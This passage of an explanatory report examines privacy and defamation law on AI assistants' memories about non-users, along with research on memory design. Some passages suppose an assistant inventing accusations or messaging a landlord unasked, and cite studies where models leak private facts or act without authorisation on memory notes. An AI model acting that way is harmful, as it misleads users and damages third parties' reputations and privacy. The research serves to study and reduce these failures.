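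In May 2025, the president of Poland's data protection authority expected a decision within weeks, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (Newman, 2025). It is unclear whether the authority issued one. Like the Italian investigation, the complaint predates Ireland's role, so OpenAI could raise the same objection to a Polish decision. The Court of Rome's ruling does not bind Polish courts, but they would be interpreting the same EU rules.

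A decision on the merits could help Ben by clarifying what OpenAI must do when someone asks for a correction. But it would concern mistakes in a professional biography, and Olejnik could see those mistakes himself and disprove them with ordinary documents.

### Canada's findings on ChatGPT

The most detailed findings come from Canada, where the federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) on 6 May 2026, after a three-year investigation. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began, and made no finding on memory. Canadian privacy law also relies much more on consent than the GDPR does. OpenAI refused to let the investigators examine its systems, so they often had to rely on the company's descriptions.

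OpenAI argued that the laws did not cover answers that people generate and use for personal or domestic purposes. The four authorities replied that this exemption protects individuals, not an organisation that runs a commercial service. Recital 18 of the GDPR supports the same conclusion.

The authorities also looked at how OpenAI trained models on users' chats. Its filter at the time removed certain identifiers but could leave in opinions and characteristics, including those of another identifiable person. It might have removed a phone number from Anna's March message but kept the references to the drinking and the theft. OpenAI had not measured whether its models would disclose opinions or rumours about people.

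The authorities nevertheless considered this use of chats proportionate. OpenAI used only a small part of them, disconnected them from users' accounts and told its reviewers to leave out anything that might be personal information. But the federal, Alberta and British Columbia authorities held that OpenAI should have obtained express consent.

The authorities meant consent from users. They asked what ChatGPT users could expect to happen to their messages, but didn't separately ask what the people mentioned in those messages could expect. They were more careful about people described on web pages. OpenAI wanted to assume that anything people had posted about others was lawfully published, and the authorities rejected this because the person described may never have known about the post. That objection applies at least as well to private chats, since a user cannot consent on behalf of someone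 they mention.

OpenAI has since replaced the filter with its own tool, which masks names and other identifying details of private individuals before training. After some extra training on a public benchmark, the tool found 98–99% of the personal information in it and wrongly flagged 3–6%. Masking could do a lot to keep Ben out of future models, but it would not work for memory, because the assistant needs to know in October that "Ben" is the man from the March chat.

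Ben would have more trouble with how OpenAI handles individual requests. The company gives people access to training data only if it can link the data to them, for example through an email address or phone number. Someone with a common name learns only whether that name appears in the data. OpenAI also corrects or blocks information only after verifying that it is about the person who asked. The authorities found this inadequate for the older models. The federal commissioner then accepted OpenAI's improvements, partly reasoning that information the company can't link to one person may not be that person's information. This argument is weaker for memory, because Anna's account supplies the link that a huge, unsorted collection of text lacks.

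One improvement is that ChatGPT can, after a correction request, search the web for current information before it answers questions about the person. This helps a professor whose employer ChatGPT gets wrong, but a web search can't establish whether Ben took Anna's money.

Quebec's authority made the finding that could help non-users most. Since September 2023, Quebec law has required products with privacy settings to start with the most protective ones. ChatGPT's training setting was on by default. OpenAI argued that the rule covered only disclosing data to outsiders, but the authority held that it also covers collecting, using and retaining data. Ben depends on the settings Anna leaves on, and OpenAI had told the investigators that only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out of training by October 2023. The finding is limited to training, but if the authority applied the same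 reasoning to memory, providers in Quebec might have to leave memory off until a user asked for it.

The investigation ended without a fine. OpenAI disagreed with the findings but made several commitments, and the federal commissioner declared the case conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta considered the consent problem unresolved because their laws do not allow a company to infer consent from changing public expectations of AI. One of OpenAI's commitments is to test a safeguard that makes its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' underage relatives, who may well have no account.

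### Twoo and the "invite a friend" button

Companies were collecting data about non-users long before AI assistants, mostly from their customers' address books. Twoo, a Belgian social network for meeting new people, let users import their contacts and invite them to join. It selected all the contacts by default, so users had to deselect anyone they did not want to invite. On 14 May 2020 the Belgian Data Protection Authority fined the company behind Twoo €50,000.

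Twoo relied on its users' consent. The authority held that users could consent only for themselves, not for the people in their address books. The household exemption did not cover Twoo either. Inviting a friend may be a private matter for the user, but Twoo was processing the contacts to run and expand its business.

The authority did accept that Twoo could rely on legitimate interests to briefly compare the contacts with its member list and show users which of their friends had already joined, as long as it then deleted everyone else's data. The authority called this "compare and forget".

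OpenAI's contact feature may keep the codes of phone numbers after comparing them, even if the numbers' owners have never joined. OpenAI would have difficulty justifying this under the Belgian approach.

### WhatsApp and non-users' phone numbers

The Irish Data Protection Commission's 2021 decision on WhatsApp matters more for ChatGPT, because the same authority is now the lead regulator for OpenAI. WhatsApp users could let the app read the phone numbers in their address books to find out which contacts used the service. WhatsApp converted non-users' numbers into codes, deleted the numbers and kept the codes with a record of which users had uploaded each number. When a non-user joined, WhatsApp could update the contact lists of users who had uploaded that person's number.

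WhatsApp argued that it handled these numbers only on its users' behalf. The commission disagreed and treated it as a controller, because WhatsApp had decided how the feature worked and what happened to the data. The same reasoning would make OpenAI responsible for the note about Ben.

WhatsApp had designed the codes so that each could stand for at least 16 different phone numbers, and in its draft decision the commission did not consider them personal data. Other national authorities objected, and the dispute went to the EDPB. In July 2021 the EDPB decided that the codes were personal data, because WhatsApp stored them with the numbers of the users who had uploaded the original numbers. Knowing whose address book a number came from makes it much easier to work out whose number it is. Likewise, "my ex" could refer to almost anyone until the provider looks at whose account the phrase is in.

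The commission fined WhatsApp €225 million, including €75 million for failing to give non-users the information that Article 14 requires. It allowed WhatsApp to provide this information in a public notice rather than contact each non-user, as long as the notice was separate from the information for users and easy for non-users to find. OpenAI has a roughly similar notice for uploaded phone numbers, and the WhatsApp decision gives Ben a good argument that OpenAI also needs one for people whom users write about.

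WhatsApp also challenged the EDPB's decision in the EU courts. The General Court dismissed the case in December 2022, ruling that WhatsApp could not sue over a decision addressed to the national authorities. In February 2026 the CJEU overturned that ruling, held that WhatsApp could sue, and sent the case back without deciding whether the codes were personal data. The CJEU's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* probably does not help WhatsApp much, because WhatsApp held both the codes and the information that narrowed them down.

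### A phone number and an accusation

The address book decisions are good precedents on who is responsible and whom the company must inform, but they are less useful for deciding what should happen to an accusation.

A service can compare a phone number and then forget it because it needs the number only to look for a match. An assistant with memory has to keep what Anna told it to use it in later conversations. A number is also easy to find and check. Ben can supply it, prove that it is his by replying to a text message, and have the company search for it. A search for Ben's name could miss what Anna said about the theft, because she may have described it in five different ways without naming him.

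Neither the Belgian nor the Irish authority had to weigh anything like Anna's account of her relationship with Ben. The account is about her life as well as his, and if he was violent, the assistant may need it to give her safe advice. Someone may also have to decide whether it is fair to Ben and whose version is true. A phone number raises neither question, and Anna loses almost nothing if the assistant deletes Ben's, since she still has it in her phone.

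On the other hand, an accusation can do Ben far more harm than an uploaded phone number. The number might bring him an unwanted invitation or reveal that he has joined a service, but a stored accusation can influence advice about him for years, and an agent could repeat it to his landlord. Unlike a phone number, the claim about his drinking is also health data.

If Ben complained to the Irish Data Protection Commission, it could reuse much of what it decided about WhatsApp's responsibility. But it would have no precedent for what to do if Anna insisted that the accusation was true.

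## What can a non-user do where the GDPR does not apply?

If Anna lives in San Francisco and has her account with OpenAI's American company, the GDPR probably does not cover what she writes about Ben, even if he lives in Amsterdam. Apart from its rules for companies established in the EU, the GDPR applies only if a company offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. A company that stores one Californian's remarks about a Dutchman isn't obviously doing either. But if Anna lives in Utrecht and her account is with OpenAI Ireland Limited, Ben has GDPR rights even if he lives in California.

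Where the GDPR doesn't help, Ben has to rely on another country's data protection law or, in the United States, mostly on the courts.

### Five other data protection laws

The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Brazil and India all have an exemption for private life.

| Law | Whom the exemption protects | Can Ben see data that Anna supplied? | Can he have them corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | An individual in a purely personal or household activity | Yes, if a reasonable and proportionate search finds them | Yes |
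| Canada's federal private-sector privacy act | An individual with only personal or domestic purposes | Yes, but normally without personal information about others | Yes, if he demonstrates an error |
| Australia's Privacy Act 1988 | An individual acting for personal, family or household affairs | Yes, unless this endangers someone or unreasonably affects another person's privacy | Yes, also if they are misleading or irrelevant |
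| Brazil's General Data Protection Law | A natural person with exclusively private and non-economic purposes | Yes | Yes |
| India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | An individual with a personal or domestic purpose | No, because he never consented to the processing | No, for the same reason |

All five exemptions protect Anna but not the company that runs her assistant. The important differences between the laws are in what Ben can ask the company to do.

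Australia's rule on correction suits Ben well because he can point out that "Ben stole from the user" is misleading without Anna's doubts, even if nobody ever learns what happened to the money. The UK has the clearest rule for protecting Anna. Its Data Protection Act 2018 treats a source's identity as information about another person, so the company can withhold her name unless she agrees or disclosure would be reasonable. The EDPB's reading of the GDPR protects her identity less.

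Ben can do the least under India's act. It grants rights of access, correction and erasure only for data that a company processes with the person's consent. It also has no general legitimate interests ground, so the company may have no lawful basis for keeping the claim. Ben could complain about that, but he couldn't first find out what the claim was. These parts of the act take effect in May 2027, under the timetable that the Indian government published in November 2025.

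### California: correction without deletion

The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to companies that do business in the state and exceed certain thresholds for revenue or data. It does not apply to Anna, because she isn't a business. It gives rights to "consumers", defined as all California residents, so Ben qualifies if he lives there, even if he isn't a customer.

The act words his three main rights differently:

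- **Deletion** (section 1798.105) covers personal information about a consumer that the business has collected "from the consumer".
- **Correction** (section 1798.106) covers inaccurate personal information "about the consumer" that the business maintains.
- **Access** (section 1798.110) covers the specific pieces of information the business has collected about the consumer, and the categories of sources they came from.

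Ben cannot use the right to delete to have the note removed, because the company collected the information from Anna, not from him. He can ask the company to correct the note, since the right to correct doesn't depend on who supplied the information. He can also ask to see it, but the company can describe the source as "users" without naming Anna.

Section 1798.145(k) may take much of this away, because it excludes information that belongs to another natural person or that the business maintains on that person's behalf from these requests. Anna's chat log closely fits this description, since the company keeps it for her to reread. The company would probably argue that it keeps her assistant's memory for her too. Ben could reply, as he would in Europe, that the note is the company's own work, but in California any rights he has in the note depend on winning that argument. The act also includes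 a general protection for other people's rights and freedoms, which would help Anna if Ben had been violent.

If Ben gets past this obstacle, the state's regulations on correction are favourable to him. A business must consider all the circumstances, including how it obtained the information. If it is not the source and has no documents that support the information's accuracy, the person's own denial may be enough. The company does have the March chat, but this proves only that Anna made the accusation. Ben's denial might therefore be enough to correct the sentence "Ben stole from the user", but the chat is good evidence for "Anna said in March that she was fairly sure Ben had stolen money".

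The business may delete disputed information instead of correcting it if deletion does not harm the person. So Ben could ask for a correction and get a deletion he had no right to demand. If the business refuses to correct information it has collected and analysed about his health, such as the claim about alcoholism, he can add a statement of up to 250 words for each disputed item.

He would still have trouble proving that he is the right Ben, because the act does not require a business to link information to people if it doesn't already do so. If the company refuses, he generally cannot sue, because the act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches and leaves the California Privacy Protection Agency and the attorney general to enforce its other rules.

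Some other states use broader wording. Virginia's law, for example, lets residents have a company delete data it "obtained about" them as well as data they provided.

### When only Anna reads the accusation

Defamation is the obvious claim for someone falsely accused of theft. Under American law, Ben would have to show that the company communicated a false statement of fact about him to someone else, that it was at least negligent, and usually that the statement harmed him.

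The accusation only has to reach one person other than Ben, and Anna counts. If the assistant writes to her in October, "Since Ben stole from you, keep everything in writing", it has communicated the accusation. But Anna made the accusation herself and will probably recognise it. She already believed it, so it is hard to see how the sentence damaged Ben's reputation with her. Ben could plausibly argue that she was only "fairly sure" in March and became certain because her assistant kept repeating the claim as fact, but he would have to prove what changed her mind.

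Ben's claim is stronger if the assistant adds an accusation that Anna never made. Suppose it tells her that Ben also stole from his previous girlfriend. Anna now believes something worse about him, and she got it from the company's product.

A harsh assessment is harder to classify because American law protects opinions, but the Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies false facts. "Ben sounds selfish" implies very little, but a clinically worded report that scores him 26% for truthfulness may imply that someone has tested him.

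Passing the text on matters even more. If Anna sends such a report to Ben's employer, she is responsible for publishing it. The company might also be responsible if it could foresee that she would send it. That is easy to show if she asked for "a report for Ben's employer". If an agent sends the accusation to her landlord on its own, the company is even more directly involved in the publication.

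Jane Doe's lawyers call the reports about her defamatory, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* does not list defamation among her claims. She is suing for negligence, negligent entrustment (giving a dangerous thing to someone unfit to have it), defective design, failure to warn and unlicensed psychological counselling. The counselling claim does not depend on whether "26%" is a fact or an opinion. In Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026), health care lawyer Nathan Mubasher considered the claim about the clinical-style reports the most viable of the suit's new theories, though he knew of no court that had tested it against an AI company.

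### Walters v. OpenAI

The leading American judgment on defamation by a chatbot is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided on 19 May 2025. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT answered that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. The lawsuit did not involve Walters. Riehl soon established that the answer was false and never published it.

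The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three main reasons. First, it held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link he supplied, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and he had the real complaint. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth, which is the stricter standard for public figures. Third, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage, and the court found no basis for presuming any.

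Each reason would apply differently to Ben. Riehl, a journalist, could check the answer against a document, but Anna has no document showing whether Ben took the money. A general warning about errors would also be less likely to make her doubt a claim she made herself. If the assistant invented a second theft, she would have more reason to believe it than Riehl had to believe the story about Walters.

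Ben is a private person, so he would normally need to prove only negligence. A letter from him explaining the error would help, because the company could no longer say that it had no reason to check. He might also recover damages without proving a specific loss. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had falsely told five subscribers that a building firm was bankrupt. The Supreme Court allowed presumed damages because the report did not involve a matter of public concern. A private quarrel over a deposit isn't a matter of public concern either, although a jury might presume very little damage if Anna was the only reader.

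The Georgia judgment shows how a company can win when the reader distrusts the answer and nobody else sees it. It does not bind other courts or give AI companies general immunity.

### Does Section 230 protect generated text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 might provide that immunity. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If Anna posted her accusation on a social network, Ben could usually sue her but not the network. A service loses this protection if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

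A company could argue that its model only processes material from others (Anna's messages and the text it learned from). An opponent could reply that the model generates the wording, so the company helped create it. Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned towards this view at the 2023 oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, suggesting that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting or digesting what others wrote. But the Supreme Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230, and OpenAI did not rely on the section against Walters, so the question appears to remain open.

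Immunity for a stored claim probably depends on how much the assistant changed it. A search that shows Anna her own March message is close to ordinary hosting, but the memory note is different. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court said that a website keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling in a user's message, but loses it if it removes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal an artwork.

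Removing "fairly sure" is less drastic than adding the diagnosis, because Anna did accuse Ben. But both changes help make the note defamatory, so the assistant's maker would have a better defence under Section 230 if the assistant kept Anna's doubts.

### Does a provider have to warn the person in danger?

Negligence fits cases like Doe's better, because the harm includes threats and stalking as well as false statements. American law does not ordinarily require anyone to control another person's behaviour or warn a possible victim, but a special relationship can create such a duty.

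California's Supreme Court recognised such an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he later killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

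Several lawsuits now test whether an AI company has a similar duty. The widow of a man who died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the complaint alleges that the gunman's questions, taken together, gave reason for concern that he was planning to cause harm, perhaps at the university. It also calls ChatGPT's unsafe condition a substantial factor in the injuries. She says OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone when police might need to act, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

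OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also said publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources. The widow replies that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That answers a free speech defence but doesn't establish a duty to warn. She has to base that duty on her allegation that the gunman's questions revealed enough about his plans.

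On 10 February 2026, eight people were killed in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence, and its staff had discussed calling the police but decided against it. The province sued OpenAI in federal court in California on 21 September, alleging that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but that OpenAI's leadership declined. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court and notes that its first claim relies on Tarasoff.

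OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, because they involve its police, mental health care and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It has since also denied that a chatbot developer has the same special duty to warn as a psychotherapist, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company adds that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of the attacker's requests and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI could use those numbers as evidence that ChatGPT was designed to respond carefully, but they also show how many warning signs its systems had registered. The motion to dismiss was still pending in early December.

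Doe's case for a duty is stronger in one respect, since she told OpenAI who she was and whom she feared. Her lawyers allege that OpenAI's design encouraged delusions, that the company failed to warn the people named in the man's chats, and that it was wrong to restore his account. Mubasher told Daily Journal that restoring the account was much harder to defend than the model's behaviour, because a person had made that decision with full information. Robert Tauler, another lawyer outside the case, thought the link between ChatGPT and the harm was "very attenuated". OpenAI can argue that the man might have harassed Doe anyway.

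A broad duty could endanger people like Anna. If she wrote in anger that she could kill Ben, a cautious company might warn him, even if he had been violent. A company may have only a few messages from which to judge whether a threat is serious, whereas a therapist knows the patient. Courts could limit the duty to cases where trained reviewers have found a credible threat or an identifiable target has asked for help. That would cover Doe, but it wouldn't help Ben if he were innocent and his only problem were a false note in Anna's account.

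### Getting the chats through a lawsuit

Someone who sues in the United States can ask for evidence, which may reveal more than a GDPR access request would. Doe's lawyers obtained an order for the man's chat logs within days. But Ben would need a plausible claim before he could ask for Anna's logs, and he may not know enough to make one.

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts when communications services may disclose the contents of users' messages, could also be an obstacle. OpenAI relied on it to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Corley ordered their release in early December 2026. According to IT之家, she found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applied to ChatGPT, or that the company lacked the power to consent to disclosure.

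The decision concerned court records already in the lawsuit, so it does not settle what Ben could demand from OpenAI. If other judges agree with Corley, though, the act will be a weaker defence against people who want to see what an assistant stores about them, and it will protect Anna's chats less well. Corley allowed small redactions, including of passages about living people, which is one of the few ways any of these American cases has protected non-users who were not suing.

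### May a court cut off a user's access?

In Doe's case, the temporary order kept her former boyfriend off ChatGPT. Law professor Eugene Volokh sees no First Amendment problem if OpenAI chooses to suspend an account. A court order is different because it uses state power to restrict what someone can write and read. The man was not a party to the lawsuit, so he had no chance to object.

At the hearing, OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from many social media sites. OpenAI argued that barring the man from ChatGPT for every purpose would likewise be far too broad, since he might want to use it to look up a recipe or find a lawyer.

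Volokh concedes that an emergency order may be justifiable, especially if a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously mentally unwell. Doe's former boyfriend had been found unfit to stand trial, but he had not been convicted. The order covered one company's products for about three weeks, whereas the North Carolina law applied to a class of people who had already served their sentences. These differences support a short emergency order better than a permanent ban, and the court would still need to hear the man before extending the order.

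OpenAI could assert his rights on his behalf. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed the chatbot company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. But on 21 May 2025 the judge denied the company's motion to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", a qualification that Eric Goldman's blog highlights in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts the judge's scepticism with the Walters judgment two days earlier.

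Anna's own messages are speech even if a model's output is not. A company also represents its user imperfectly, because it may prefer to close an account rather than defend it.

A narrower order would answer more of the objection. The Supreme Court assumed in Packingham that a state could still prohibit specific conduct, such as using a website to gather information about a child. By analogy, a court could order OpenAI to stop helping the man write reports about Doe or messages to her, and leave him free to use ChatGPT for everything else. Her request for a general ban on diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people goes much further, and could stop Anna from asking whether Ben's behaviour fits a pattern of abuse.

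The narrower order would be harder to enforce. OpenAI would have to recognise Doe in the man's chats even if he never used her name, and to do that it would need to keep some information about her.

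## How can memory systems limit lasting claims about non-users?

Many of the problems with the note about Ben began when the software wrote it. A better memory system could have saved less, kept Anna's doubts, or left the note out of unrelated tasks. No memory system can establish whether Ben took the money, but a well-designed one would rely on that claim in fewer answers.

Designers can limit a claim about a non-user when the software saves it, while the software stores it, when the software retrieves it for a new task, and when someone wants it deleted. Researchers have tested several of these options, nearly always with invented users.

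### Keeping sensitive claims out of memory

The simplest option is to filter notes before the software saves them. A model checks whether each note is about someone other than the user and concerns a sensitive matter such as health, sex life or crime. If both are true, the software doesn't save the note. Anna would still get advice about Ben in March, because the filter doesn't affect the current conversation, but she would have to explain the background again in October.

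That does her little harm if the background is a quarrel about money, but if Ben was violent, a filter that drops every accusation of crime also drops the warning that keeps her from meeting him alone. Designers could make an exception for the user's safety, but the filter would then have to detect violence in remarks as vague as "he was in one of his moods again".

The assistant could also ask Anna before saving anything sensitive about another person. Some users already worry about this. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for health and relationship advice, participants had more privacy concerns about relationship advice, and some acknowledged that the other person had not consented.

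In *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that replaces private details with vaguer versions before saving them. It keeps the exact values in a separate store and releases them only if a task needs them and the user agrees. In tests with invented users, the system recognised 99.2% of the private details. When a task needed only the user's preferences, it exposed an exact private value in 0.33% of answers, compared with 16% when the model received the whole chat history.

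The system looks for 37 types of personally identifiable information, such as email addresses. An accusation can take almost any form, so these results probably overstate how well a filter would catch one. The permission also comes from the user, so Anna could release a detail about Ben without asking him.

Commercial products save a lot by default. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, mentioned these details in ordinary-looking chats, and then asked the assistants what they remembered. After the researchers deleted the chats, leaving only the saved memory, ChatGPT still had 80.7% of the attributes and Claude 31.3%, though nobody had asked either of them to remember anything.

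When the researchers also pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember", Claude stored half of the identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses. It had previously stored none. Anna could accidentally bypass a filter in the same way if she asked for help with an old email to Ben that contained the words "remember that you still owe me €400".

Some sensitive claims emerge only after the filter has run, when the assistant combines separate notes. Suppose Anna mentions in one chat that Ben spends his Tuesday evenings at a certain community centre, and weeks later pastes in the centre's timetable, which lists a support group for drinkers on Tuesdays. Each note is harmless alone, but an assistant that retrieves both can infer that Ben probably attends the group. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemJoin, a set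 of 288 invented cases like this. In each, several sessions together reveal a sensitive fact that no single session contains and that a later task doesn't require.

The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was tested on the cases with six memory systems and instructed not to volunteer private facts. Depending on the memory system, it stated the complete sensitive fact in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. With the full chat history, the figure was 22.9%, so memory systems that pass on only a few notes reduced these disclosures but did not eliminate them.

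### Keeping the source, the date and the doubt

If the software does save a claim, it can also save who made it, when, and how sure that person was. The person's level of certainty may matter most. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied an AI agent that decides on access requests from an employee called Alice. Alice may only view files, but a user has casually mentioned that she was promoted to admin. Two tools that developers use to add memory to AI applications, mem0 and LangMem, stored this remark as an established fact every time, while a simpler system that saved each message word for word never did.

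Kwon then gave five models the same false claim in different wordings. When the note described Alice as an admin without any hedge, every model wrongly granted access in 81% of cases. Adding "a user states" changed nothing for three models and almost nothing for a fourth. But when the claim was worded as something a user thinks, none of the five granted access. Most models, however, treated "reportedly" like a plain statement of fact.

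Naming Anna as the source may therefore not be enough to protect Ben. "The user said that Ben stole money" could affect an email almost as much as "Ben stole money", while "the user suspected, but was not certain, that Ben had taken money" is more likely to make the model careful. However, Kwon's test is about access rights, and a model that is cautious about a doubtful promotion may still write a coldly worded email. Recording Anna's doubt also doesn't help Ben if she never expressed any.

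In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a more reliable way to preserve a claim's source. They wrote 350 pairs of chat histories, with the same claim in both histories of each pair. In one history the user made the claim, and in the other it came from a source the user had never endorsed, such as an outside document. They tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models, and in 48 of the 49 combinations the system sometimes saved an unendorsed claim as if the user had endorsed it.

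They then tested whether models would act on such notes. Given a bare note, the models took an unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases. Mentioning the source in the note's text reduced this to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the note could be used for reduced it to 5.8%, or 2.7% when the source was also mentioned. In a test of the whole process, where software assigned the labels, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero. The models completed about 40% of the legitimate tasks with or without the labels.

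The labels could help Ben, but not under the policy of Zhan and colleagues, which treats anything the user states directly as authorised. That makes sense for Anna's own address, but it would also give the top rating to her claims about Ben. A memory system for personal life needs a separate label for statements about other people that lets the assistant use them to advise Anna but not to inform her landlord.

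### The note about Ben as a structured record

With these changes, the sentence about Ben could become a record like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Person | Ben, the user's former partner |
| Claim | The user suspected, but was not certain, that Ben took money when he moved out |
| Source | The user, in a chat in March, with a link to her message |
| Evidence | None mentioned |
| Ben's account | Unknown |
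| Allowed uses | Advising the user on money matters with Ben |
| Excluded uses | Messages to other people, assessments of Ben's character |
| Expiry | After 12 months, unless the user renews it |
| Copies | Memory summary, search index |

The record doesn't mention Ben's drinking because the filter removed it. Most of the other fields follow proposals from research. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how AI agents keep track of evidence, recommends storing a memory's source, date, update history, later uses and any conflict with other evidence. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) proposes records that separate what the system observed from what it inferred.

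This separation matters for a note such as "Ben is probably dishonest", which Anna never said. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes DerivAudit, which checks whether the conversation history supports a memory before the system saves it. Such a check could reject the general verdict on Ben's character and keep the suspicion about the money. But it would also accept a false accusation that Anna had clearly made, because a record of the source can't establish whether a claim is true, as *Eywa* (2026) notes about its own memory system.

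A record is longer than a sentence, and every extra word in the context takes computing time. To limit this, ordinary software can read the expiry date and the list of uses, and pass the model only the claim, its source and its date. The greater risk is that a model fills in the fields wrongly. If Anna had mentioned a bank statement and the model had entered "None mentioned", the record would be unfair to her and look more reliable than the old note.

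### Letting claims expire

An expiry date helps because an assistant usually isn't told when something stops being true. Kwon also tested this with conversations in which Alice really had been an admin but later lost the role. If someone mentioned the change in the same session, both memory tools updated their notes and the agent made no mistakes. If nobody did, the tools kept the old fact with no sign of its age, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

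Different claims need different expiry periods. A remark that Ben is drinking again may be out of date within weeks, and the suspicion about the money is mostly no longer useful once he and Anna have settled the deposit. A warning about violence can matter for years, so the assistant should ask Anna before letting it expire.

*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) suggests that future work try a softer method, giving old memories less weight and leaving a marker so that someone can still check what the system once stored. This protects Anna from losing something useful, but it protects Ben much less than deletion would, because the claim is still stored and a question about him could bring it back.

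Expiry also fails if it applies only to the note, because a background process could write the same note again from the March chat, with a new date. The software therefore has to stop using that passage of the chat for memory, even if Anna can still read it.

### Retrieving a claim only where it fits

Most research on what an assistant should do with stored information starts from contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that information should be shared only as the norms of its original setting allow. "Context" here means the social situation, not the text a model receives. For example, a doctor may share what a patient says about an illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Under this theory, sharing information can violate privacy even if the information isn't secret. Anna told the assistant about Ben to get advice, so using her claim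 to advise her fits the setting, but repeating it to a landlord doesn't.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respect such limits. They invented ten users with about 147 personal facts each and gave every user about 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or an employer. GPT-5 imitated people with three different attitudes to privacy and labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. The researchers counted only facts on which all three agreed. The model being tested then received all of a user's facts and wrote the message.

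The researchers measured completeness, the average share of necessary facts that the message included. They also measured a worst-case violation rate, the share of facts that the model revealed at least once where it should not have, across all tasks and five attempts at each. If a model reveals a fact with probability *p* in one answer, the probability of revealing it at least once in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 5% risk per answer becomes about 23% after five.

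GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 14.8%, but included only 43.9% of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B included 57.6% of them but had a violation rate of 69.1%. GPT-5 included 56.6% and had a violation rate of 25.1%. With a single attempt at each, GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, so a short test would have made it look almost safe. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

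The models often chose the right subject but included the wrong details. For example, one message to a human resources department about a change in benefits included the user's divorce case number. This limits what designers can achieve by sorting memories into compartments. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues investigate this approach in *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, using fixed subject areas, flexible ones and a two-level tree. Compartments could keep Ben out of an answer about a spreadsheet, but the suspected theft belongs under both relationships and money, so it would probably still appear in the October email about the deposit.

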